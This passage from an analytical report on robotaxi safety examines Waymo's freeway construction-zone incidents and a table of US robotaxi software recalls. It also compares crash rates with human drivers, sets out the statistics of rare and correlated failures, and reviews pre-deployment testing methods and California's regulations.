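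Fleet size still allows a rough calculation. Waymo reported 13 events in about the first 26 weeks of public freeway rides, or 0.5 a week. It reported 11 in the 20 weeks between June 25, when freeway driving resumed, and November 9, or 0.55 a week. Dividing the later rate by 1.16 to adjust for the larger fleet gives about 0.47, so R is about 0.95, which is no visible improvement. The estimate is crude because Waymo left some spring events out of its list and restricted freeway driving for part of that period.

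Fleet growth also explains the timing poorly, because a fleet that grows steadily should produce a steady rise in events. Neither Rivers nor Wilkins mentions any event between late June and October, and then eleven occurred within 40 days. This cluster suggests that something changed around the end of September, such as a software release, more night-time roadworks or the arrival of sixth-generation cars on freeways. Or perhaps nothing changed on the road, and the events only seem clustered because Waymo began its chronology on October 1.

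The remaining explanation is that the system has a broader blind spot for temporary road layouts, and each fix covered only part of it. In most driving, a car can follow the map and the painted lines, but cones, closure signs or a police car holding back traffic override them for a few hours. A system that learned mainly from ordinary traffic could give these temporary signals too little weight, or fail to recognise them in arrangements missing from its training data.

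Several facts support this explanation. The failures happened in two metropolitan areas, at signs and at cones, and continued after an update meant to improve recognition. The autumn events involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so a fault in one generation's hardware is unlikely to be the whole cause. Wilkins quotes a phrase describing the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits it to California's DMV, but his link leads to the federal recall report, which is probably its source. If so, Waymo had dropped the June report's "and/or" and now accepted that recognition was part of the problem.

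But the 13 spring events happened on only three days, and the number of separate closures is still unknown, so a few badly marked closures could account for much of the total. The cause could also be a fault in maps or hand-written rules that both generations share.

A broader blind spot is the most plausible of the three explanations for the freeway failures, and growth probably made them more frequent. A narrow fix better explains the school bus record, because the NTSB has documented a pass caused by something the hotfix wasn't meant to change.

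The June remedy may have partly worked by slowing the cars, which a count of incursions wouldn't show. In June, Waymo described cars that "enter and drive at speed" in construction zones, and one part of the update slowed cars that detected they might be in one. The November description of the defect doesn't mention speed. If the cars in October and November entered closed lanes at 25 mph rather than 60, the danger to road workers fell considerably, even if the number of incursions didn't. But the speeds aren't public, and the change in the description may only reflect different wording.

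Driverless cars can't enter closed freeway lanes while the freeway pause lasts, so months without an incident won't show that the next remedy works. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, Paoletto reported, and California will lift its restriction only once the company demonstrates effective corrective action. The most useful figures Waymo could submit are how many closed lanes its cars encountered during those tests and in how many of them the specialist had to take over.

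## Counting failures and comparing their rates

From January 2023 to early December 2026, US robotaxi companies recalled their driving software at least 16 times. Waymo filed eight of these recalls, Zoox five and Cruise three. The list is probably close to complete. Cruise and Zoox assign their own numbers to their recalls, and the known numbers have no gaps. A recall tracker's page, *Waymo Llc*, counts six Waymo recalls up to June 2026, covering 13,057 vehicles, and the six listed below match that total. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the other two, both from November.

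The table lists the failing stage as "mixed" when the company or an investigator named more than one stage, even if they joined the stages with "or".

| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Behaviour | Failing stage | Confidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Hit a bus that bent in the middle | Prediction | Stated |
| Nov 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Pulled over after a collision when it should have stayed put | Mixed: perception and policy | Stated |
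| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Hit a pickup on tow | Prediction | Stated |
| Jun 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Hit a wooden pole | Perception | Stated |
| Aug 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Braked hard without need | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Braked hard without need | Prediction | Stated for one of two crashes |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Hit a car that stopped to give way | Prediction | Stated |
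| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Mixed: perception or policy | Unknown which |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Moved off beside a person lying on the road | Perception | Stated |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Mixed: prediction and policy | Stated |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines near intersections | Mixed: perception and policy | Stated |
| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater | Policy | Stated |
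| Jun 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Mixed: perception and/or policy | Stated for Phoenix, unknown for the Bay Area |
| Jul 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Drove into heavy smoke at a fire | Perception | Stated |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Mixed: perception and policy | Stated, at second hand |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for an officer | Unknown | Unknown |

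The vehicle counts for Cruise's later recalls come from the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) and *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). The count for Zoox's braking recall comes from *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking*, another tracker page.

On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could stop detecting a person lying right next to it. Cruise's car had lost track of a pedestrian in a similar position 19 months earlier.

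The smoke recall followed a single event in June 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene that had no cones around it, braked hard and reversed out with a remote worker's guidance. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes the lane crossings to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The grade therefore changes from "unknown" to "stated", and the failing stage is mixed.

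### What the totals can't show

Perception alone accounts for three recalls, prediction alone for four and policy alone for one. Six involve more than one stage, and two have an unknown cause. The ranking of the stages depends almost entirely on how one counts those eight.

| Stage | Recalls where it failed alone | Including mixed recalls | Including unknown recalls where it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
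| Perception | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Prediction | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Policy | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Policy's share of the recalls could be anywhere from 6% to 56%, depending on how the mixed cases are counted. Leaving those cases out would make it look as if robotaxis almost never choose badly, when policy may have contributed to more than half of the recalls.

How a failure is classified can also depend on the source. As NHTSA quotes it, Cruise's recall after the San Francisco dragging describes a car that pulls over "instead of remaining stationary", which sounds like a policy error. Only Exponent's much longer engineering analysis revealed that the car had first placed the impact on the wrong side. If that analysis had stayed private, the row would be labeled "policy". Other rows based only on a short recall report could be wrong in the same way.

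A bigger problem is that companies help decide what becomes a recall. By the time Zoox gave way to NHTSA and recalled its hard-braking software, all the affected cars had been running a new version for four months, according to NHTSA's published chronology. Waymo finished its update for gates and chains in December 2024 and decided on the recall the following May, which it said was "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Cruise's braking recall came 20 months after NHTSA opened its investigation, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. Because of these delays, the number of recalls per year (two, three, six and five) is a poor guide to whether the software was getting worse.

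Recalls also differ widely in how many events they cover. Zoox recalled its software after one encounter with smoke, and again after 62 lane crossings. The recalls involve about 126 known events, excluding the two recalls whose failing stage is unknown. The eight recalls with a single failing stage account for only 10 of those events. The lane crossings make up nearly half of the 126, mostly because Zoox searched its own driving data for them. A company that didn't search would have had fewer to report.

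Failures that outsiders can see are probably more likely to lead to recalls. News outlets report a car in a creek, and school bus cameras record cars that pass illegally. But if a car detects a pedestrian half a second late and still stops, outsiders see no sign of the error. The table therefore probably omits perception and prediction errors that later steps correct, and nobody outside the companies can say how many there are. It also omits whole companies, such as Avride, although NHTSA is investigating 16 of Avride's crashes.

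The vehicle column doesn't help with counting failures or comparing their rates. Waymo's eight recalls add up to 22,033 vehicles, about five times its current fleet, because each new recall counts many of the same cars again. Zoox's count fell from 332 to 105 because the December 2025 recall included test cars with safety drivers and the smoke recall covered only driverless robotaxis, not because its fleet shrank.

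### Earlier attempts to count causes

Researchers have sorted much larger sets of failures, though the best-known study is now dated. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements from California's early test filings, which covered about 1.1 million miles. They used software to match the words in each company's description against a dictionary of faults, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% of the total in perception and 20% in decisions and control.

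Those shares don't transfer to today's robotaxis. The software studied is several generations old, the study has no separate category for prediction, and the labels depend on how each company chose to describe its own takeovers. Disengagements also reflect different failures from the recalls, because a test driver takes over when something looks wrong, while the recalls mostly concern cars with no human driver.

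Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) used crash records instead, in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They compared crashes that happened in similar circumstances and found that automated vehicles did better than human drivers in most of them. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, when automated vehicles' odds of a crash were about five times higher, and turns, where they were about twice as high. The low-light result might suggest a perception problem, but this is a guess because crash records don't show which stage of the driving system failed.

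Newer counts by stage are hard to find. California's decision to abolish disengagement reports won't help, since the older studies relied on them.

Language models could do the sorting faster if they had the right data. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* tested this on kitchen-robot failures that experts had already explained. A vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) wrote an explanation of each failure, and a second model compared it with the expert's. The second model judged that the two agreed in 76% of 100 simulated failures but only 57% of 30 real ones. The vision-language model also had the robot's action plan, which helped it distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly. Public robotaxi records contain no such plan, so a model working from crash narratives would probably do worse.

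### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

These counts don't show whether robotaxis are dangerous overall, because they don't account for miles driven. Relative to mileage, Waymo's crash record looks very good. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and Rivers reports the company's claim that they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, explain the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA up to January 2025 by the miles its cars had driven without a human driver. For the human rate, they used police crash records and traffic estimates from the same areas. They left out freeways, adjusted for injuries that never reach a police report, and accounted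 for Waymo's cars spending more time in busy parts of a city.

The study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. If a fleet had 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, the reduction would be 85%, but the interval would still be about 44% to 98%, even if the human rate were known exactly. The result is good evidence that the cars were safer, but much weaker evidence of how much safer. Waymo's newer figure, a 95% reduction, is based on more miles, so its interval should be narrower, though Rivers doesn't give one.

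Brady (2025) reported that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. These analyses aren't fully independent, because Ars Technica republishes some of Understanding AI's articles, and any outside analysis has to rely heavily on Waymo's own crash reports.

Insurance claims are a better cross-check because the people who file them have good reason to report their losses. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to newer human-driven cars, which have more safety features than the average car.

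Excluding people who are drunk, exhausted or on their phones from the human benchmark doesn't change the result much, though it is fair to argue that a robotaxi should be held to a higher standard than those drivers. Suppose drunk drivers cause 30% of serious crashes and we remove those crashes from the benchmark. A fleet with 85% fewer crashes than the original benchmark would still have about 79% fewer than the adjusted benchmark (0.15 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.21).

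The objection about deaths is stronger. Americans die in traffic at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 200 million miles of average driving would produce about 2.4 deaths. A fleet with the average death rate would still have about a 9% chance of no deaths over that distance. That means 200 million miles is not yet enough to support confident claims about fatal crashes, especially because death rates differ between city streets and freeways.

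The totals also combine years of different software, a weakness that Koopman pointed out after the school bus regression.

### How a safe fleet can have a blind spot

Suppose that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, which is 80% fewer. Over 100 million miles, that is 80 crashes instead of 400. Now add one rare situation, such as a lane closed by cones, which a car meets once every million miles. Human drivers wrongly enter the lane one time in 1,000. The robotaxis do so 30% of the time, because they all share a blind spot. (All of these figures are invented.)

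In 100 encounters, the robotaxis enter the closed lane 30 times. If one in 100 of those entries injures somebody, the blind spot adds 0.3 injury crashes to the total of 80, and the fleet's advantage over human drivers falls from 80% to 79.9%. The change is this small even though the robotaxis enter the closed lane 300 times as often per encounter as human drivers do.

So Waymo's crash rates and California's freeway ban are compatible. A road worker standing behind the cones has good reason to care more about the 30% than the 80%. But the ban doesn't prove that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. In the example, taking every robotaxi off every road because of this blind spot would prevent 0.3 injury crashes and cause about 320 if human drivers drove all of those miles instead. Keeping the cars off freeways, where the problem is, makes much more sense.

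A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers in one situation requires the human failure rate in that situation, because people often fail at the same things. When a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, five human drivers passed the bus too. According to the NHTSA filing, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the December 2025 recall. Axios reported that Waymo believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers at this. That may be true, but Waymo hasn't published the two rates, and the later passes in Austin can't confirm or refute the claim without a count of the school buses the cars encountered.

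### Choosing what to divide by

A rate is events divided by exposure, and measuring exposure in miles can make a rare failure look negligible.

Waymo's 12 school bus citations came over about seven weeks, when its system was driving about 2 million miles a week. That is a little under one citation per million miles, over roughly 14 million miles. But the failure rate depends on how often the cars met a stopped school bus. If they met one every 50,000 miles, they had 280 encounters and a failure rate of 4%. If they met one every 500,000 miles, they had 28 encounters and a failure rate of 43%. Both estimates fit the public record equally well.

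### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Companies often report that a failure hasn't happened again. Zoox told NHTSA that neither of its two braking problems had recurred after April 28, 2024. The value of such a statement depends on how many times the cars encountered the same situation afterward, and Zoox's chronology doesn't give that number.

If a system fails with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

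(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound at 95% confidence, so the true rate may be far lower. With one failure instead of none, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

If a fleet meets 600 stopped school buses after a software fix and waits properly for all of them, the upper bound on its rate of illegal passes is 3/600, or 0.5%. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses in the next school year could therefore still pass 50 of them illegally. Lowering the bound to one expected pass a year would take about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass. With only 30 such encounters, the bound is 10%, so a short period without failures after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

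### Why a thousand identical cars are not a thousand drivers

The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent, but robotaxi encounters are far from independent because cars with the same software are likely to respond to the same scene in much the same way. If the first car waits for a bus at a particular stop, the next 29 cars probably will too, and their success adds little information about a stop with a different layout.

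Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If encounters come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* encounters are worth only about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that the 600 encounters happened at 20 bus stops, with 30 at each. If ρ is 0, they count as 600 and the bound is 0.5%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 39 and the bound is nearly 8%. If ρ is 1, so that every car does the same thing at a given stop, they count as 20 and the bound is 15%. The public has no way to estimate ρ, but for identical software it must be well above 0. It also won't be exactly 1, because traffic, light and the position of other vehicles vary from one encounter to the next.

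The same correction applies to failures, so the seven Bay Area cars that drove between cones on one day may count for little more than one failed test.

Correlation also makes mass failures more likely, even if the average number of failures stays the same. If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of failing in tomorrow's storm and they fail independently, about 10 will fail, and the chance of 30 or more failing is tiny. If they all share one flaw that the storm has a 1% chance of triggering, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average is 10 in both cases, but 1,000 stopped cars would block a city's ambulances, whereas the city could tow 10 in an afternoon.

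## What testing before deployment can find

Testing before deployment can find a flaw that all of a company's cars share. The chance that it will depends largely on how often the tests put the software in the situation that triggers the flaw.

### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose that a situation arises *r* times per mile and that the system fails in it with probability *p*. Failures then occur at a rate of *rp* per mile. If they occur at random, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* miles is

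1 − exp(−*rpm*).

Suppose a car encounters a coned-off freeway lane once every million miles and wrongly enters it one time in ten. That is one failure every 10 million miles on average, so testers would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A hundred test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need more than eight years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet would have needed 15 weeks at its autumn 2025 pace of 2 million miles a week, but it was carrying passengers.

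If testers set out the cones themselves, the chance of seeing a failure no longer depends on *r*, the rate at which the cones appear in ordinary driving. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1, this passes 95% at 29 trials.

| Chance of failure at each encounter | Road miles for a 95% chance of seeing one | Staged trials for the same chance |
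|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 million | 5 |
| 10% | 30 million | 29 |
| 1% | 300 million | 299 |

Engineers who simulate a lane closure 29 times need to vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the traffic and the car's speed, because 29 identical runs are little better than one. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) ran the same simulated tests on the same software about ten times, and the scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

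Somebody also has to think of the lane closure before it can be tested. The methods below differ mainly in how much they depend on people thinking of such scenarios in advance.

### Replaying recorded drives

Replay is one of the cheapest tests, so it makes sense to run it first. Engineers feed sensor recordings from old drives to the new software and compare its output with what happened. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this as one form of "simulated deployment", which individual developers can run on their own at a very large scale.

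Replay is good at exposing regressions in perception, such as when a new release fails to track a cyclist that the old one tracked. It can also expose prediction errors, because the recording contains what every road user did next.

Replaying a recorded drive becomes less reliable when the new software acts differently from the old. If the original car passed the cyclist at a steady speed and the new release brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car will be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 13.5 metres behind after three. In the replay, a vehicle that was following 10 metres behind would drive through it. A real driver would have braked, and the cyclist might have pulled out sooner, but the recording can't show either reaction.

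Waymo fills this gap with models of human behaviour. The 2020 paper describes these models as critical to judging whether a collision would have happened, and notes that pedestrians and cyclists add further uncertainty. Replay can therefore make a policy error look harmless, or a sensible change look dangerous, if the outcome depends on other people's reactions. Replay also covers only the roads and conditions Waymo has already driven in.

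### Testing components on labelled data

Engineers can test perception separately by having people label the objects in recorded data and scoring the detector against those labels, which exposes perception gaps directly. Waymo's scenario tests rely on this separate testing because trying every possible appearance of every object could take hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios, according to Kusano and colleagues.

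A good average score can hide a poor score on something rare, and a small sample gives little reassurance. If the test set has 40 closure signs and the detector finds them all, its true failure rate could still be about 7%.

Tests that score single images also miss unstable classification, one of the failures in the Tempe crash. They can't expose policy errors, such as driving into floodwater the car has detected.

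### Simulated scenarios

Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user did something surprising and the car had to react urgently. Most were based on test-track recordings of staff acting out the conflict at a safe distance. Engineers could then change the recorded positions or speeds to make a collision more likely.

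Waymo compared its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a human driver. In each of 35 groups of scenarios, the software had to have no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo used a version of the model that reacts faster.

These tests can expose late detection, wrong predictions and bad evasive manoeuvres. But they leave out:

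- conflicts that the robotaxi itself starts, such as entering a closed lane
- sensor failures and other faults
- knock-on collisions with road users who weren't part of the original conflict, such as a motorcyclist behind a car that brakes hard

The group scores can also hide a blind spot. Suppose a group has 300 scenarios, and the software does better than the model in 15 and worse in 10. The software passes, even if all 10 involve the same kind of scooter. Waymo's reason for scoring groups is that beating the model in every variation isn't feasible, partly because the model gets the best result of braking, swerving left or swerving right, without having to choose in advance.

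Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. One Waymo release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the one before. Waymo found that the new software braked earlier and harder, while the old software had braked lightly and passed close by. The company considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the release still met the criteria.

Waymo has since published more about how it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, one of which is collision avoidance testing. Others cover some of what that testing leaves out, including obedience to traffic rules, improper stops, and dangerous situations that the car creates. For priority rules, Waymo may measure success per encounter, so it may know how many school buses its cars have met, a figure that outsiders lack.

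The paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not what score it requires. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

The human model has also changed. Scanlon (2026) reported that Waymo's software prevented 12 of 16 simulated collisions, while the human model, NIEON, prevented 10. Sixteen collisions are too few for that difference to mean much, although the software also reduced the risk of serious injury more, by 93% compared with 84%.

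In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a "reference driver" it developed with TU Delft. NIEON mainly models when a person would react to a threat, while ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates danger and avoids conflict. Critics said this anticipation was missing from Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision. Simulating that collision with ReD would be a good test of both the model and the criticism.

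### Closed-course tests

Testing the real car against staged hazards on a closed course can expose sensing limits and braking problems that a simulator misses. Waymo also uses the track to check the simulator. Before each new driverless launch described by Kusano and colleagues, it repeated about 70 scenarios with soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. A specialist sat behind the wheel but let the car continue even if it was going to hit the dummy.

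The simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions as occurred on the track, and if the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. This is a sensible way to keep the simulator from being too optimistic overall, but comparing totals can miss errors that cancel out. Ten simulated collisions against eight real ones would pass the collision test even if they happened in different scenarios.

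Seventy scenarios are only about 0.5% of 13,000, and they include only those that are safe to stage. Waymo can't use soft dummies to test a high-speed conflict with a truck or a tram. The people who set out cones on a closed course also know what the cones are meant to represent, so the course may lack the odd arrangements that cause trouble on a real road.

### Supervised road driving

Test driving with a person behind the wheel is the first stage that can reveal situations nobody thought of. When the driver takes over, engineers simulate what the software would have done next. The result is more credible than a full simulation because only the last few seconds are simulated.

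Waymo used this method to check its library of scenarios. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which another road user had started the conflict. The library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%, so Waymo added more scenarios. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library hadn't included.

Supervised driving mostly exposes failures that a test driver notices in time. If a car drives past a sign without hesitation and the driver also misses it, there may be no takeover to investigate. When a driver takes over early, engineers can only estimate whether the car would have recovered. By the arithmetic above, a test fleet also drives too few miles to have much chance of meeting the rarest situations.

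### Limited driverless release

The final test is a small driverless service. Paoletto reported that Waymo still expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. Favarò and colleagues explain that when Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how quickly the release spreads across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. A single event can block or restrict a deployment, and has done so.

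A mileage cap limits discovery as much as it limits harm. With a cap of 1 million miles, the chance of seeing the example's lane-closure failure is about 10%. Frequent software updates also reduce the chance of discovery. At 2 million miles a week, a company that replaced its software every month would have a 58% chance of seeing the failure in any one version. It can combine miles from several versions only if the relevant behaviour hasn't changed, which it can't be sure of without testing.

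This stage is the first to expose problems with having no driver, such as a car that gets stuck and needs someone to retrieve it. It still misses problems that appear only in larger fleets. Twenty cars in a power cut won't overwhelm a team of remote agents, but a larger fleet could, and simulating the queue of requests for help might reveal that danger.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when a system works as built, classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer can change the system or restrict where it drives, then test the result. The developer has to find unknown hazardous scenarios before doing the same for them. Developers following the standard aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

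How fast the unknown group shrinks depends on what it contains. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that surprises on the road have a "heavy tail", meaning that very rare types make up much of the total. If a developer fixes each type of surprise after meeting it once, the expected rate of surprises after *m* miles is

Σ *r*ᵢ exp(−*r*ᵢ*m*),

where *r*ᵢ is the rate of type *i*. Imagine 50 types that each occur once per million miles. Together they produce a surprise every 20,000 miles. After 3 million miles of driving and fixing, 95% of the problem is gone.

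If there were instead 50,000 types that each occur once per billion miles, the car would still meet a surprise every 20,000 miles. But nearly every surprise would be new, so fixing every type found in the same 3 million miles would leave 99.7% of them. Removing 95% of the types would take 3 billion miles, roughly 15 times what Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

If a quarter of the 419 simulated collisions Waymo reviewed fell outside the library, roughly a quarter of the next batch would have too, had Waymo added nothing. That is a large share for a company with more than ten years of road testing, and it gives some support to Koopman's view. But almost half of the gaps involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces and driveways, so a modest number of additions could have covered many of them. The one-quarter figure is also from 2022, when Waymo was moving into denser streets,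 and it depends on how finely one divides scenarios into types.

Koopman's argument is strongest if every surprise needs its own fix. A system that slows down for anything unfamiliar could handle thousands of types of surprise it has never met. Learned systems must generalise to some extent to drive at all, but how far they generalise is an empirical question. As one of its twelve criteria, Waymo tracks how often it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate over many miles would be good evidence against a heavy tail, but Waymo hasn't published the rate.

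### Searching simulators for rare failures

Researchers can use a program to search for unexpected failures. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner in version 7.0.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They extracted from its code 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning right at traffic lights. They then combined the transitions they could test with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. The program ran each resulting scenario, scored how close it came to a failure, altered the most promising ones and ran them again.

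In 20,635 tests, researchers found 520 cases in which the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its trip. They traced these to 15 root causes and wrote fixes for four. The failures from those four causes disappeared without obvious side effects.

A search like this is well suited to finding policy errors and doesn't need to start from a list of accidents. But this one explored only 63% of the decision branches in the planner's code, and it couldn't test some transitions because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary details. The method also relies on code with a readable structure. A learned planner has no explicit list of transitions to extract, so researchers would have to guide the search by the car's behaviour alone.

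The 2.5% failure rate in testing doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road, because the program searched for scenarios likely to cause failures. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each failure by *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* on the road and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the search.

Suppose a vehicle cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and a simulator includes such a cut-in in half of its runs. Each failure after a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 200 of 10,000 runs fail, all of them after a cut-in, the estimated failure rate on the road is 200 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or one failure in 250,000 trips. Simulating 10,000 ordinary trips would probably have produced no failures.

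The estimate is only as accurate as *f*. If close cut-ins are ten times more common than the developer believes, the true failure rate is also ten times higher. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) suggests that this kind of error is a real danger. It compared Waymo's public dataset, which researchers use to model human driving, with independent recordings of traffic, and found that the Waymo data under-represented short gaps between vehicles and sharp braking. The two sets came from different places and periods, which may explain part of the difference, and Waymo has far more data for its own simulator than it has released.

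### From the simulator to the road

A simulator also has to produce realistic sensor data, or its tests won't show how well a car perceives real scenes. In February, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars may never have encountered. Engineers can describe a scene in words or alter a recorded one. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

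Waymo's model can generate what the sensors would detect along a path the original car never took, which replay cannot do. It also makes unusual scenes much easier to test. However, much of what it learned about rare events came from ordinary video, and it was then trained to convert that into lidar data. It might produce a flood that looks right to a person but reflects laser pulses incorrectly. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements comparing generated floods with real ones.

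Failures in generated scenes are useful because engineers can check them on a track or against real recordings. A pass is weaker evidence because the generated hazard may have been easier to detect than a real one.

### Giving the planner false information

Fault injection tests what happens when perception goes wrong. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information passing from a simulated car's perception to its planning and control. The car had to get through an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed its path. The researchers ran 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 that each had one of six distortions.

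Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift in objects' perceived positions all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the closest distance to other vehicles but didn't significantly raise those odds. A developer could use results like these to decide which perception errors to fix first.

Adding phantom objects is useful because some earlier methods altered only objects that were really in the scene. Those methods could make a car miss a pedestrian but couldn't make it brake for one who wasn't there.

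The test measures how much harm a perception error does, but not how often the error happens. A developer needs to know both, because a dangerous error that almost never occurs may matter less than a mild one that occurs every day. The results come from one type of intersection in an open-source simulator, so the ranking could differ for a robotaxi on a freeway.

Fault injection is harder in a single end-to-end network because it may have no separate description of the scene to alter. Even in Waymo's design, deleting a cyclist from the list of objects might leave traces of the cyclist in the learned data that accompanies the list.

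### What the law requires before driverless service

No major jurisdiction requires a company to show that its cars are safe through test driving alone, and none realistically could. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average German driver at about one per 100,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least as safe would take about 300,000 hours without an accident, and a new software version could weaken that evidence. Regulators therefore rely on a mix of minimum mileage, documents and inspections. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that approaches to approving robotaxis differ widely.

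In the United States, federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA doesn't normally test or approve how well an ADS drives before it enters service, so the states largely decide whether it can. Arizona relies mainly on a company's statement that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. Texas introduced a state authorisation in 2026, but it is also based largely on what the company certifies.

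Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

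The combined 100,000 miles would give about a 1% chance of exposing the lane-closure failure, and only a 10% chance even if the car entered every closed lane it encountered. The mileage rule can reliably catch only failures that happen at least about once every 33,000 miles, which makes the safety case the more important requirement.

According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company needs a modified permit for any of seven types of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation. Modifying a permit brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. A routine software update may not be one of the seven, even though it can introduce a serious regression. The Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service separately. After the DMV approved a larger operating area in November 2025, Waymo also filed documents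 with the commission.

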